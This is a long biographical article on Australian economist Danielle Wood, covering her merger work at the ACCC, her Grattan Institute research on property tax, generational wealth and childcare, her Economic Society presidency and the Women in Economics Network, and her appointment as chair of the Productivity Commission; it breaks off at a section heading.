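# Danielle Wood: economist, Grattan Institute chief executive and chair of Australia's Productivity Commission

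## Education and early work in competition economics

Danielle Wood (born 1979 or 1980) is an Australian economist who has chaired the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent advisory body on economic policy and regulation, since 13 November 2023. She is the first woman to hold the post. She previously ran the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank in Melbourne, and before that worked on mergers at the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition law. She is also a former president of the Economic Society of Australia, the professional association for economists. She co-founded the Women in Economics Network, which is linked to the society and works to raise women's share and standing in the profession.

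The Productivity Commission makes recommendations but has no power to decide policy. Parliament established it under its own Act in 1998 by merging three older agencies, and its origins go back to the Tariff Board of the 1920s. Most of its work starts when the Treasurer sends it a question with terms of reference and a deadline, usually nine or twelve months away. In an inquiry, commissioners and their staff take public submissions, hold hearings and write a report, which the government must table in Parliament within 25 sitting days of receiving it. The government chooses most of the questions but has no say over the Commission's answers, which it is free to ignore.

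The ACCC has stronger powers. It can demand documents and testimony, and it can take businesses to court, where a judge decides. According to an ACCC speech, the Federal Court found that the architecture firm Ashton Raggatt McDougall and its former managing director had attempted to rig bids for a $250 million university building. Until 2026, the ACCC also had to persuade a judge to block a merger if the companies refused to back down.

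Wood worked at the Grattan Institute from 2014 to 2023. Its staff research policy and argue for it in public, according to The Conversation. The institute has no legal powers, so any influence its staff have comes from persuading others.

### Training and first jobs

Wood's school in Adelaide, Walford Anglican School for Girls, did not teach economics in the final year, so she took the classes at Eynesbury Senior College, also in the city. Her teacher there seems to have influenced her considerably. The University of Melbourne's alumni profile, *Danielle Wood*, says her year 12 economics teacher showed her how theory could affect the world beyond the textbook. In the University of Adelaide's *The time for economists is now* (2020), she also credits a high school teacher with steering her towards economics at university.

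Wood graduated from the University of Adelaide in 2001 with first class honours in economics. Her earliest research was about wine. Bottles of the same label from different years resell at very different prices at auction, yet wineries release them at fairly steady ones. In a 2002 discussion paper, *What Determines the Future Value of an Icon Wine?*, Wood and Kym Anderson, an economist at the same university, asked how much of the later price a buyer could predict on the day of release. They took auction prices for four South Australian reds (Penfolds Grange, St Henri and Bin 707, and Henschke's Hill of Grace) and fitted a hedonic model, a regression that explains a good's price by its characteristics. The weather in the growing season, changes in grape growing and winemaking, and the wine's age all helped to explain the price differences between vintages. The *Journal of Wine Economics*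 published a later version covering three wines in 2006. The *Danielle Wood* page on RePEc, a research database, attributes these papers to the Grattan economist. It lists among the works citing them several by Orley Ashenfelter, the Princeton economist who pioneered this kind of analysis for Bordeaux.

The 2006 article lists her affiliation as the Productivity Commission in Melbourne and is one of the few dated records of her first job. She had joined the commission as a graduate and rose to senior research economist. Around the start of this period she also earned a Master of Commerce at the University of Melbourne, again with first class honours, which the university dates to 2005. When she returned to run the commission, she told an interviewer for Qantas' *Danielle Wood Explains the Importance of Good Leadership* that some of the staff still remembered her as a graduate, and that knowing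 the job "on the ground" was a huge advantage.

She moved from the commission to NERA Economic Consulting, a private firm that sells economic studies and expert testimony to governments, companies and law firms, with competition among its main subjects. She then joined the ACCC. When the Grattan Institute announced her departure in 2023, it listed her ACCC positions as principal economist and director of merger investigations. Women for Media's directory for journalists uses the shorter title "Mergers Director". The titles suggest that she both did economic analysis and ran investigations. A later ACCC organisation chart places the chief economist and the merger investigations branch in separate divisions.

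Wood's biographies, including the Productivity Commission's official one, *Danielle Wood*, do not give exact years for her jobs at NERA and the ACCC. The University of Melbourne says she spent three years at the ACCC. If she went straight from there to Grattan in 2014, she would have joined the ACCC in about 2011. The public record does not connect her with any named merger, as a consultant or as an official.

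While working in the field she studied for a second master's degree at Melbourne, in global competition and consumer law. Her reason was practical: lawyers and economists work side by side on these cases, and she wanted to "speak both languages". The university lists the degree under 2015, though she finished the study in 2014. (The University of Adelaide added an honorary doctorate in 2025.)

### How a merger investigation works

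In Wood's time, section 50 of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 prohibited any acquisition that would substantially lessen competition in a market, or would be likely to. Companies had no duty to tell the ACCC about a deal in advance. *Mergers*, Australian Competition Law's summary of the regime as a government review found it in 2015, describes three options they had. They usually asked the ACCC informally for its view. They could also apply for formal clearance, with a right of appeal to a tribunal, but nobody ever had because the paperwork was so heavy. Or they could ask the tribunal to authorise the merger because it would benefit the public. The ACCC's *Draft merger review process guidelines* (2013) dealt with the informal route, so an ACCC merger director of the period would have worked with those procedures.

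A merger investigation starts by defining the market. The standard method is to imagine that a single company controlled all the products of the two merging firms, and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by a small amount, say 5 per cent, and keep it there. If too many customers would switch to something else, the investigator adds the closest substitute and asks again. The market is the smallest group of products for which the price rise would be profitable. Investigators apply the same test to geography, since shoppers in Hobart can't switch to a supermarket in Perth.

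The way a market is defined can settle a case by itself. In *A tale of two cities*, Hay and Murdoch (2013) discuss a 1994 dispute in which the Full Federal Court upheld a decision to stop the grocery wholesaler Davids from buying another wholesaler, QIW. The purchase would have made Davids the only supplier to independent grocers in the area. Yet those grocers faced strong competition for shoppers from the big chains, which ran their own warehouses. Davids would have had a monopoly in a market limited to wholesaling to independents, but would have looked much less powerful if the chains' own supply had been counted.

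After defining the market, the investigator measures its concentration, usually with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index runs from close to zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

In an invented example, firms A, B, C and D hold 30, 20, 30 and 20 per cent of a market. The index is 900 + 400 + 900 + 400 = 2,600. If A buys B, the merged company has 50 per cent and the index becomes 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, a rise of 1,200. The rise always equals twice the product of the two merging shares, here 2 × 30 × 20, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

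The thresholds come from the ACCC's 2008 Merger Guidelines, which the lawyers' handbook Chambers' *Merger Control 2024* still lists as in use. The ACCC was less likely to have concerns if the index after the merger was below 2,000, or if it was above 2,000 but had risen by less than 100. The merger of A and B would leave the index above 2,000 and raise it by twelve times the 100-point limit. The ACCC also encouraged companies selling substitutes or complements to notify it of a merger if their combined market share would exceed 20 per cent. A and B would have 50 per cent.

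But the result depends on the market definition. Suppose the investigator finds that customers would readily switch to a neighbouring product, and that adding it doubles the size of the market. The four original firms now have 15, 10, 15 and 10 per cent, and ten small firms have 5 per cent each. The merger raises the index from 900 to 1,200, well below the 2,000 mark, even though A and B are the same firms as before. This is why companies and regulators spend so much effort arguing about where a market ends.

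A deal that crosses the thresholds may still be allowed, because they are only a screen. The investigator then looks at what would constrain the merged firm, including whether a new competitor could enter soon enough and on a large enough scale to undo a price rise, whether imports are a threat, and whether C and D have spare capacity. Large customers may also be able to bargain hard or sponsor a new supplier. The investigator also considers how closely A and B compete now. If most customers who leave A go to B, the merged firm can raise A's price and keep much of the business that A would previously have lost, even with C and D still in the market.

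The ACCC's *Merger assessment guidelines*, the current successor to the 2008 document, class that last problem as "unilateral effects". They deal separately with "coordinated effects", the risk that the remaining firms will find it easier to move their prices together without an explicit agreement. That risk depends on whether each firm would gain by deviating from the shared pricing, and on whether the others could punish it for doing so. Mergers between a supplier and its customer have their own chapter.

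Finally, the investigator has to decide whether the evidence shows a substantial lessening of competition, which means comparing the likely future with the merger to the likely future without it. *The fairest of them all?* (Bull and Wood, 2012) considers how to make this comparison when a company has several would-be buyers. The name and field make it fairly safe to infer that this is the same Danielle Wood. The ACCC tended to compare the proposed purchase with a purchase by a rival bidder. Bull and Wood likened this approach to a "beauty contest" and argued that in most circumstances the right comparison was with the status quo.

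The choice of comparison matters if, in the earlier illustration, B is for sale after years as a weak competitor and an energetic outsider has also made an offer. A's purchase removes a weak rival compared with the status quo, but it looks much worse compared with a sale to the outsider, because it prevents B from becoming a strong one. The ACCC's approach has some merit, since an owner who wants to sell may not carry on as before. But it requires the regulator to predict whether the outsider would have completed the purchase and how it would have run the business. Bull and Wood cited Metcash as one of many examples of the ACCC's approach. The ACCC tried to stop the wholesaler Metcash from buying the Franklins supermarkets, partly on the basis that another buyer would otherwise take them. The Federal Court rejected the ACCC's case in 2011, and an appeal failed the same year.

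A companion article in the same journal, listed in Australian Competition Law's *Reading Room* as "Holding out for a hero", dealt with mergers between potential competitors. The concentration index is least useful for these deals. If A buys a start-up that has not yet sold anything, the index rises by 2 × 30 × 0, or zero, however strong a rival the start-up might have become. The investigator instead has to judge how likely the start-up was to enter the market and how much difference its entry would have made.

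### The 2023 competition review and the new merger law

Wood returned to competition economics in 2023, while still at Grattan, when the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, appointed her to the expert panel advising Treasury's competition review. By January 2025 the Productivity Commission listed her as an ex-officio member of the panel, meaning that she now held the seat because she was the commission's chair.

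Merger law was the review's largest target. In an article abstracted in LexisNexis' *Competition & Consumer Law Journal Volume 32 Part 1*, Marcus Bezzi, a former senior ACCC official, credits the review with the new merger system, modest improvements to the ACCC's investigative powers and the revival of National Competition Policy. The panel advised ministers, who made the decisions, so it would be a stretch to credit Wood with any single provision.

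The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, told the Treasury taskforce that Australia should not lean towards blocking mergers whose effects were uncertain. It argued that most mergers are good for competition, so wrongly blocking one is a worse mistake than wrongly allowing one. It accepted that purchases of potential competitors deserved attention, including "killer acquisitions" meant to eliminate a young rival, but did not think they justified relaxing the standard of proof. ICLE may well be right about most mergers, but that is less helpful in judging the few that reach a full investigation, because an earlier screen has already picked them out as doubtful.

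Parliament passed the new law in 2024, and it came into full operation on 1 January 2026. As Australian Competition Law's *Mergers* explains, it replaced voluntary notification with a mandatory and suspensory system, under which companies must notify deals above certain thresholds and wait for a decision before completing them. The ACCC can now block a deal itself, without seeking a court order. The critics had more success on the standard of proof. To block a deal, the ACCC must still be satisfied that it would, or would be likely to, substantially lessen competition, although that phrase now expressly covers creating, strengthening or entrenching a substantial degree of market power.

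Early experience suggests that difficult merger reviews will be slow. *Your Local Experts in Merger Analysis*, a running analysis of the new system by the consultancy Brattle, found two mergers in the in-depth second phase. It expected the review of Ampol's purchase of the fuel retailer EG Australia to take 197 days and the review of Coles' purchase of a single supermarket and liquor site in Kalgoorlie to take 238 days, including days when the official clock was stopped. Brattle also estimates that the ACCC recovered about $5 million less from companies in the first half of 2026 than it had forecast, which could lead the ACCC to change its fees.

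## Budget research and leadership at the Grattan Institute, 2014 to 2023

Wood moved from merger investigations to tax and public spending when she joined the Grattan Institute in 2014. She was a fellow there in 2016. By April 2020 she directed its work on budget policy and institutional reform, a program later renamed Budgets and Government. In July 2020 she succeeded John Daley, the institute's founding chief executive, and held the job until 10 November 2023.

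One of her early subjects was the federal deficit. In 2015 she and Daley warned that the government's path back to surplus relied on optimistic growth forecasts and on rising wages pushing people into higher tax brackets. A year later, in *Hot property*, Daley and Wood (2016) argued that the government could raise revenue with little harm to the economy by reducing two tax breaks for investors.

### How Grattan makes and funds its reports

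*Hot property* is a fair example of how the institute works. Daley and Wood wrote it with a colleague, Hugh Parsonage, using tax office statistics and a long-running household survey. People working in policy and a committee of the institute commented on it. The three writers took responsibility for the conclusions, which funders and reviewers may not share, according to the front matter.

Grattan published the report online on 25 April 2016, with a summary and the chart data, a day after Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull and his treasurer, Scott Morrison, had ruled out changing either tax break in the May budget. An article in The Age the next morning presented the findings as a way to inform the coming election campaign. Grattan's staff also put old proposals to governments again through budget submissions, apparently so that a costed plan would be ready when a government eventually wanted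 one. As chief executive, Wood repeated the case against these tax breaks in *The Orange Book*, a set of recommendations for the incoming government, which the mortgage industry magazine MPA covered in *New report calls for next government to ditch property investors' favourite*.

The institute began in 2008 with an endowment, mostly from the federal and Victorian governments, and it also takes money from foundations and companies. Its supporters in 2019 included the Myer Foundation, National Australia Bank, Westpac, Woodside and McKinsey. Corporate money creates a risk of bias, but Westpac, a big lender to landlords, was already a supporter in 2016 when Daley and Wood recommended taxing landlords more. That is some evidence of independence, although it doesn't show which subjects, if any, the institute avoids.

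### Property tax and *Hot property*

Negative gearing happens when the interest and other costs of a rental property exceed the rent. In 2016 Australian landlords could deduct that loss from their wages before working out their income tax. If they sold the property at a profit after owning it for more than a year, they paid tax on only half of the gain.

The two rules are worth more together. Suppose a landlord in the 47 per cent tax bracket loses $10,000 on a property and then sells it for $10,000 more than she paid. She breaks even before tax, but the loss cuts her tax by $4,700 and the gain adds only $2,350, leaving her $2,350 ahead. She also gets the deduction before she pays tax on the gain, which works like an interest-free loan from the government.

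Daley and Wood put the cost of the two tax breaks at about $11 billion a year. In 2013-14, Australia's 1.3 million landlords made a combined loss of $11 billion on their rents. Daley and Wood found that the top tenth of earners, ranked by income before rental losses were deducted, received almost half of the benefit. The Property Council, an industry group, had described nurses, teachers and clerical staff as the main beneficiaries, and people often pointed out that most negative gearers had taxable incomes below $80,000. About 80 per cent of all taxpayers were also below that level, and taxable income understates what negative gearers earn because their rental losses have already been deducted.

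*Hot Property*, a 2016 Grattan report that Wood co-wrote, proposed cutting the capital gains discount from 50 to 25 per cent and letting investors deduct losses only from investment income. Both changes would phase in over five years and apply to shares as well as property. Together they would eventually raise about $5.3 billion a year.

Daley and Wood estimated the effect on house prices by first valuing the tax breaks that property owners would lose. Discounting the future losses at 5 per cent gave about $33 billion for negative gearing and $29 billion for the capital gains discount. Australian housing was worth about $5,400 billion, so prices would fall by about 1 per cent if they absorbed the whole loss. A second calculation, based on the fall in investors' returns, gave about 2 per cent. Both estimates were small because owner-occupiers held about 70 per cent of the property and would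 lose no tax breaks.

Turnbull attacked Labor's similar policy as a "reckless trifecta" of lower home values, higher rents and less investment, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer. In 1985 the Hawke government had stopped landlords from deducting rental losses from other income, but it reversed the change two years later over fears about rents. Daley and Wood found that, after inflation, rents had risen in Sydney and Perth, held steady in Melbourne and fallen in Adelaide and Brisbane. Because a national tax change is a poor explanation for rises in only two cities, they attributed those rises to population growth and too little building there.

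Daley and Wood also argued that when a landlord sells to a tenant, there is one less rental home and one less household looking to rent. This argument covers the short run, but not the possibility that lower returns will eventually lead to fewer new homes. They cited a 2007 paper by Abelson and Joyeux, who estimated that a 10 per cent increase in tax on rental income would raise rents by 7 per cent. They replied that Abelson and Joyeux had assumed investors' returns would recover quickly, while studies abroad had found modest effects that took more than a decade to appear. They also thought that scarce land and zoning rules limited construction far more than tax did. These are good reasons to expect a small effect on rents, but they don't show that there would be none.

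### What changed in 2026

Labor already had a plan to limit negative gearing when *Hot property* came out, so the idea did not originate with Wood. The party took versions of the plan to the 2016 and 2019 elections, lost both, and then dropped it. The Albanese government revived the plan in the budget of 12 May 2026, and the opposition accused the government of breaking an election promise.

The bill passed on 25 June after the Greens won several concessions, including a ban on a type of loan that self-managed pension funds used to buy housing (Crotty, 2026, *Negative gearing and CGT bill pass parliament*). The final House vote was 98 to 39. The bill became law the next day as the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Tax Reform No. 1) Act 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), and the main property changes start on 1 July 2027.

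From that date, investors who bought an established home after the budget announcement can deduct their losses only from residential property income, though they can carry unused losses forward. People who already owned a property at the time of the announcement can keep deducting its losses from their wages until they sell it, and so can investors who buy newly built homes.

The law also replaces the 50 per cent discount with indexation, which means adding inflation to the purchase price before working out the gain. A minimum tax of 30 per cent applies to the remaining gain, except for people on certain welfare payments. The old rules still apply to gains from before July 2027, and buyers of new homes can choose between the old discount and the new rules. On 19 August 2026, the government passed a second law that settled how the rules apply to people who acquire property through inheritance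 or a relationship breakdown, according to the Australian Treasury (2026).

Daley and Wood had proposed a different plan. They had considered indexation but rejected it because it had proved complicated in Australia between 1985 and 1999 and because they thought it taxed gains too lightly. The difference between the two plans depends on how fast an asset grows in value. The Australian Government's *Negative Gearing and Capital Gains Tax Reform* (2026) gives three examples of an investor who buys an asset for $500,000 and sells it ten years later, with inflation at 2.5 per cent. The table adds the effect of the 25 per cent discount proposed in *Hot property*.

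| Growth per year | Total gain | Taxable under the old discount | Taxable under *Hot property* | Taxable under the 2026 law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 per cent | $140,000 | $70,000 | $105,000 | $0 |
| 5 per cent | $314,000 | $157,000 | $236,000 | $174,000 |
| 7.5 per cent | $531,000 | $265,000 | $398,000 | $390,000 |

At 5 per cent growth, which the government describes as similar to the long-term return on housing, the new law is much closer to the old rules than to Wood's proposal. The two reforms give about the same result only at high growth rates.

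Daley and Wood had also opposed an exemption for new homes. They expected most of its value to go to owners of land suitable for development, although they allowed that the exemption "may be a political price worth paying". They preferred a phase-in to exempting existing investments, because older people were more likely to own them.

The official forecasts for the 2026 changes are close to what Daley and Wood predicted for their own proposal. Treasury expects house prices to grow by about 2 per cent less over a couple of years, the median rent to rise by less than $2 a week, and about 75,000 more people to become owner-occupiers over a decade. These are model results for a different package from Daley and Wood's, and nobody will be able to compare them with actual rents for some years.

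The Centre for Independent Studies (2026), a free-market think tank, objected that the government's own estimates showed fewer homes and slightly higher rents. In its response to the budget, the Grattan Institute (2026) accepted Treasury's figure of 35,000 fewer homes over the decade. Critics were right about the direction of the effect on supply, but 3,500 fewer homes a year looks small next to the more than 60,000 a year that Grattan's earlier research suggested looser planning rules could add.

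### Living standards by age

Wood had already argued in *Hot property* that younger people would pay for the tax breaks of older ones. Three years later, she made age the main subject of *Generation gap* (Wood, Griffiths and Emslie, 2019), which compared households with those of the same age in earlier decades. Older people nearly always have more wealth than younger ones because they have had longer to save, so a gap between a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old is normal. It is more worrying if today's 30-year-old is no better off than a 30-year-old was fifteen years ago.

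The Grattan Institute reported that the wealth of households headed by someone under 35 had barely moved since 2004, while the wealth of older households had grown by more than 50 per cent because of rising house prices and retirement savings. Poorer young people had less wealth than their predecessors and were far less likely to own a home. The institute warned that today's young Australians could be the first generation in memory with lower living standards than their parents.

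Wood and Griffiths blamed slow economic growth and an ageing population, but also government decisions. Older Australians paid little tax on their retirement savings and had special tax offsets, while workers with similar incomes paid full rates. Wood and her co-authors wanted to wind back age-based tax breaks, build more homes and raise economic growth.

*Forget the generation gap*, a 2019 commentary in Guardian Australia, objected that age was the wrong way to divide people up. It argued that the real split was between those who owned capital and those who lived on wages, and that inheritance would increasingly decide who belonged to which group. A young person with rich parents will one day inherit housing wealth that a retired tenant never had. The commentary drew its evidence from the body of the Grattan report, so the dispute was less about the facts than about what to do. Cutting tax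 breaks for older people would narrow the gap between age groups but do little about large inheritances.

The objection seems right about how the gap will change, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep the tax breaks, because a 35-year-old wage earner and a retiree with the same income still pay different amounts of tax, whatever their parents own.

By 2026 the argument about age had become government policy. *Capital Gains Tax and Negative Gearing* (2026), the Office of Impact Analysis' official assessment of the property tax changes, identifies the problem as younger Australians finding it harder than earlier generations to build wealth and buy a home. The opposition also used the young as an argument. Greene (2026), in *First-home buyer woes still not solved by Budget changes*, reported the complaint of the shadow treasurer, Tim Wilson, that the changes would hit people saving for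 a deposit through shares. Treasurer Jim Chalmers replied that the old discount had undercompensated shareholders for inflation. He is right for average share returns over the past 20 years, because inflation made up 53 to 56 per cent of the gain, slightly more than the old discount covered. But the minimum tax can still leave a young investor on a low income worse off.

### Childcare and women's hours of work

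Wood's next large study was about parents, mostly mothers, who wanted to work more but would gain little from it. In a hypothetical case, a mother who works three days a week could earn $250 by working a fourth. She would pay $80 more in income tax, lose $50 in family payments and spend $90 on childcare after the government's subsidy. She would lose 88 per cent of her extra pay and keep $30, so many people in her position would not work the fourth day.

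In *Cheaper childcare*, published in August 2020, Wood, Griffiths and Emslie calculated these combined losses for different families. They proposed raising the maximum subsidy from 85 to 95 per cent of the fee, up to an hourly limit, and reducing it more gradually as family income rose. The Grattan Institute's *Make childcare cheaper to recharge the economy* (2020) puts the cost at an extra $5 billion a year. GDP would rise by $11 billion a year as more parents took on paid work, and the typical mother would earn $150,000 more over her lifetime.

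Most of the $11 billion would go to families as wages, and the government would get only part of it back in tax. GDP counts a mother's extra day at work but not the unpaid care she would otherwise have provided, so the gain in welfare is smaller than the gain in output. The estimate also depends on how strongly parents respond to lower costs, and on childcare centres not raising their fees when the subsidy goes up.

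Some advocates thought the plan did not go far enough. The McKell Institute's *Reform of the Child Care Subsidy* (2020) called the existing system inefficient and unfair to working mothers, and argued for a universal subsidy. This would remove the disincentive to work that arises when the subsidy shrinks as a family earns more. Wood objected mainly to the cost. Wood, Griffiths and Emslie (2020) had calculated that a universal scheme would cost at least $14 billion more a year, nearly three times as much as their own. Their plan kept some of the disincentive to work so as to avoid paying so much to families who would have worked anyway.

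The Grattan Institute's *2021-22 Pre-Budget Submission* (2021) argued that about 90 per cent of families would be worse off if an alternative arrangement replaced the subsidy, and that even an optional alternative would make the system much more complicated. It suggested extending the subsidy to registered nannies instead.

Labor announced a similar plan in October 2020, with a maximum subsidy of 90 per cent. In an article for The Australian Financial Review (2020), Grattan welcomed it as a contrast to the government's "blokey" budget, which had concentrated on construction and manufacturing jobs. The Coalition government made a narrower change, raising the subsidy for families with more than one young child in care. Labor won the 2022 election and legislated its plan, which took effect in July 2023. Griffiths and Emslie supported the bill but wanted it to go further. Since January 2026 the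 government has also guaranteed families three days of subsidised care a week, however much the parents work. The child care subsidy proposal was probably the Grattan proposal that governments followed most closely while Wood worked there, though Labor and several other groups were also calling for similar changes.

### Lobbying, donations and public appointments

Wood's program also studied how governments make decisions. In *Who's in the room?* (2018), she and her colleagues used donation records, lobbyist registers and ministers' published diaries to see who had access to politicians. Well-funded interests, particularly businesses in heavily regulated industries, were the most active. The team recommended publishing federal ministers' diaries, disclosing donations sooner and in more detail, and capping spending on election advertising.

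Records like these can show that a company met a minister, but not that the meeting changed a decision. Wood's proposals didn't need proof of that, because disclosure lets voters and journalists judge each case. In 2025 Parliament lowered the threshold for disclosing donations and capped both donations and campaign spending.

A 2022 report in the *New politics* series examined the appointment of political allies to government posts. Wood and her co-authors searched for former politicians, advisers and party members among the appointees. About a fifth of the members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions on matters such as visas and welfare payments, had direct political connections. Such connections don't make someone unqualified, and the report did not propose a ban on appointing people who had them. Wood and her co-authors wanted the government to advertise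 each post and an independent panel to draw up a shortlist, from which the minister would have to choose. The government replaced the tribunal in 2024 with a new body that has a merit-based selection process. Wood discussed public integrity again in a 2026 speech as chair of the Productivity Commission.

### The Jobs and Skills Summit

Wood gave the keynote address at the Jobs and Skills Summit, a two-day meeting of unions, employers and community groups that the new Labor government held at Parliament House in September 2022. Unemployment was near its lowest level in almost fifty years. She argued that the government should try to keep it there, because employers who are short of staff hire people they would otherwise overlook.

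But low unemployment alone would not make people much richer. Over the long run, wages can keep rising faster than prices only if workers produce more per hour, and Australia's productivity growth had slowed. Wood called for policies to encourage new ideas and competition between businesses. She also said that many women worked part-time or in a narrow range of jobs because of childcare costs and old hiring habits. If their unused potential were an ore deposit, she said, governments would be lining up to offer tax concessions to dig it up. The joke worked well because Australia has spent a lot of public money on mining, and it summed up the argument of *Cheaper childcare*.

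The speech brought her attention well beyond the readers of policy reports. Noel Towell profiled her in the *Sydney Morning Herald* that November. In May 2023 Julie Hare called her "one of the most visible and highly regarded economists in the country" in a profile for the *Australian Financial Review*, and the newspaper asked in its headline whether she might be the most influential. The summit was not the only reason for her prominence, since she had been a regular commentator for years.

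When Wood announced she was leaving, she said she was proud that she and Daley had turned Grattan "from an institute into an institution". Aruna Sathanapally, a former barrister and senior public servant, took over as chief executive in February 2024.

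## Presidency of the Economic Society and appointment to the Productivity Commission

Wood was president of the Economic Society of Australia from 2019 to 2022, while she worked at Grattan. She was the first woman to lead the society, which began in 1925.

The Economic Society of Australia is a federation of seven state and territory branches with about 1,400 members. It publishes two journals, the *Economic Record* and *Economic Papers*, and holds an annual conference. Its founders opposed declarations of policy, and its *History of ESA* describes it as still a forum for discussion, not an advocacy group. However, it began polling economists for their own opinions in 2015, well before Wood's term. In 2020 it and The Conversation polled 50 leading economists, who overwhelmingly wanted the government to keep spending to support the economy even if debt rose substantially, according to The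 Conversation's *Should the government keep running up debt*.

The president of the Economic Society of Australia can't commit the society to a policy but has some influence over how it runs. Under the society's *Constitution* (2017), the president chairs the Central Council, which controls the society's money and appoints the journals' editors. The council has 13 voting seats, and the president gets a second vote in a tie. The president also visits the branches and gives an address at the annual conference.

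The Economic Society's list of presidents has Wood in the post until 2022 and Catherine de Fontenay from 2022 to 2025. Everyone listed before Wood is a man. Some news reports from September 2023 were out of date in calling Wood the president, including The New Daily's *Late switch hands Danielle Wood role as Productivity Commission chair* and Women's Agenda's *Danielle Wood appointed Chair of the Productivity Commission*.

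Wood is publicly named in connection with only a few of the society's public activities in those years. In 2020 she told the University of Adelaide that one of the profession's biggest challenges was the dramatic fall over 20 years in the number of high school students taking economics. In January 2022 she hosted the online ceremony for the society's 2021 national awards and prizes.

### The Women in Economics Network

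Wood probably changed the society more through the Women in Economics Network than as president. She co-founded the network in 2016, before her presidency, and chaired it for almost three years, according to *Grattan Institute CEO appointed to lead Productivity Commission* (Nath, 2023).

*Lifting diversity and inclusion in economics* (Cassells, Risse and colleagues, 2022), written by four members of the network, including Wood, is the most detailed account of it. It reports that women made up 33 per cent of Australia's economists in 2016, up from 32 per cent ten years earlier. They held only 12 per cent of professorships in university economics departments. School enrolments gave little reason to expect change, because girls' share of final-year economics students had fallen from 55 per cent in 1992 to 34 per cent in 2019 in Queensland, and from 48 to 34 per cent over a similar period in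 New South Wales.

In March 2007 the society's council discussed the "apparent demise" of an earlier women's group, and nobody volunteered to restart it. In 2016 Deborah Cobb-Clark, an economist at the University of Sydney, proposed a mentoring retreat for women. Some of the mid-career economists who attended decided to set up a permanent group, and the society's president, Matthew Butlin, supported them. They launched it at Parliament House in March 2017.

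The founders chose to make the women's network a branch of the society rather than a separate organisation, partly because they thought they could change the profession more easily from inside. A separate organisation would have had more freedom and no sceptics to persuade, but its volunteers would have had to arrange their own accounts and insurance, and many members would have paid two subscriptions. To persuade the sceptics in the society, the founders pointed out that the network could help to reverse its falling membership. Within six months of the launch, the council voted to give the network the same voting status as a state branch.

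The network tried, among other things, to make existing women economists more visible. It set up a register of speakers for journalists and conference organisers, nominated women for the society's awards and organised an all-female panel on the federal budget at the National Press Club. It also persuaded the society to relax the age limit of 40 for the Young Economist Award for people who had taken career breaks, such as to raise children. Risse (2026), another former chair, contrasts two approaches to inequality, "fix the system" and "fix the women", and the change to the award rule is a good example of the first.

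The network made a booklet and a seven-minute video for school students about the problems economists work on. Both said little about pay because research by Pugatch and Schroeder had found that advertising economists' high salaries attracted male students but put women off.

The table compares some of the figures in Cassells and colleagues from before and after the launch. The awards row adds together the society's four national awards.

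| Women's share of | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Society members | 26 per cent (early 2017) | 42 per cent (July 2022) |
| Society award winners | 2 of 48 (up to 2016) | 10 of 23 (2017 to 2022) |
| University economists | 21 per cent (2016) | 29 per cent (2022) |
| Economics professors | 12 per cent (2016) | 17 per cent (2022) |

The membership figures are the best evidence that the network made a difference. Women's share of membership reached 36 per cent within three months of the launch, and the number of women more than doubled, from 256 to 540. But economists join the network by joining the society, so the increase shows only that more women economists signed up and is not evidence that more women entered the profession.

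The link to the awards is also fairly direct, since the network nominated candidates and got a rule changed, although the numbers are small. One of the ten awards was Wood's honorary fellowship for service to the society. Cassells and colleagues date it to 2018, but according to the Economic Society of Australia's *Awards 2017*, she received it at the 2017 conference dinner.

The university figures are much harder to attribute to the network. Several employers of economists had set their own targets for hiring women, and the two counts used different methods. The 2016 figures came mainly from a survey that 18 of 41 departments answered, while the 2022 figures came from the websites of 29 universities.

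The network also took part in a randomised trial with the Australian National University and the government's behavioural economics team. Women in their first or second year of university either received a mentor, whom they met about three times over a year, or joined a control group. Forty-six per cent of the mentored students continued with economics, compared with 33 per cent of the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant and may have been due to chance.

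Cassells and colleagues reported some unflattering results when they evaluated their own organisation. In a 2021 survey of 115 people, 82 per cent agreed that the network had been good for the profession, but only 32 per cent said it had made a difference to their own career or study choices. Some members complained that the benefits went mostly to the women running it and to those who already had a high media profile. Cassells and colleagues also said it was not yet clear whether the network had made a substantive difference to student enrolments.

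In a speech to the network in June 2017, the Labor politician Chris Bowen listed economic posts that no woman had held in Australia, including treasurer, governor of the Reserve Bank and chair of the Productivity Commission. QOSHE's *It took more than a century, but women are taking charge* noted that by 2025 women led the commission, the Reserve Bank and the Treasury department. Governments made those appointments, and there is no way to tell how much the network influenced them.

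### How Wood became chair

The commission's previous chair, Michael Brennan, took office in September 2018. In May 2023 he told the government that he would not seek a second term, and the Australian Treasury's *Chair of the Productivity Commission* (2023) announced a merit-based search for his successor. Brennan had worked for senior members of the Liberal Party before a Coalition government appointed him, and Labor, then in opposition, had criticised his political connections.

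Labor's first choice to replace him also had political connections. On 24 July 2023 the Cabinet agreed to recommend Chris Barrett, a deputy secretary in Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance. Barrett had been chief of staff to Labor treasurer Wayne Swan while Jim Chalmers was deputy chief of staff, according to The Conversation's *Chris Barrett becomes new head of the Productivity Commission*. Chalmers was now the treasurer making the appointment, and some critics objected.

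They had reason to ask about the connection, but Barrett was well qualified. The Australian Treasury's *New Chair of the Productivity Commission* (2023) noted that he had nearly three decades of experience in public policy, mostly as a senior public servant and in international organisations. He had been Australia's ambassador to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and had run the European Climate Foundation.

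Barrett never started the job. Instead, he accepted the Victorian Government's offer to head the department where he already worked. The Premier of Victoria's *Statement On The Secretary Of DTF* said he would take over in December.

On 6 September Chalmers announced that the government would recommend Wood for a five-year term. In the Australian Treasury's *Appointment of Productivity Commission Chair* (2023), he praised her expertise in public policy and her leadership and "innovative research" at Grattan, and noted that she would be the first woman to lead the commission or any of its predecessors. The heads of two government departments and the Australian Public Service Commissioner had taken part in interviews for the post. This was a step towards the independent selection panels Wood had called for in her 2022 report on public appointments.

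The governor-general, David Hurley, signed Wood's appointment on 28 September. The legal instrument, the Australian Government's *Productivity Commission* (2023), appointed her full-time for five years from 13 November 2023. Brennan's term had ended in September, and an acting chair served until Wood started.

### Political reception and Chalmers's plans

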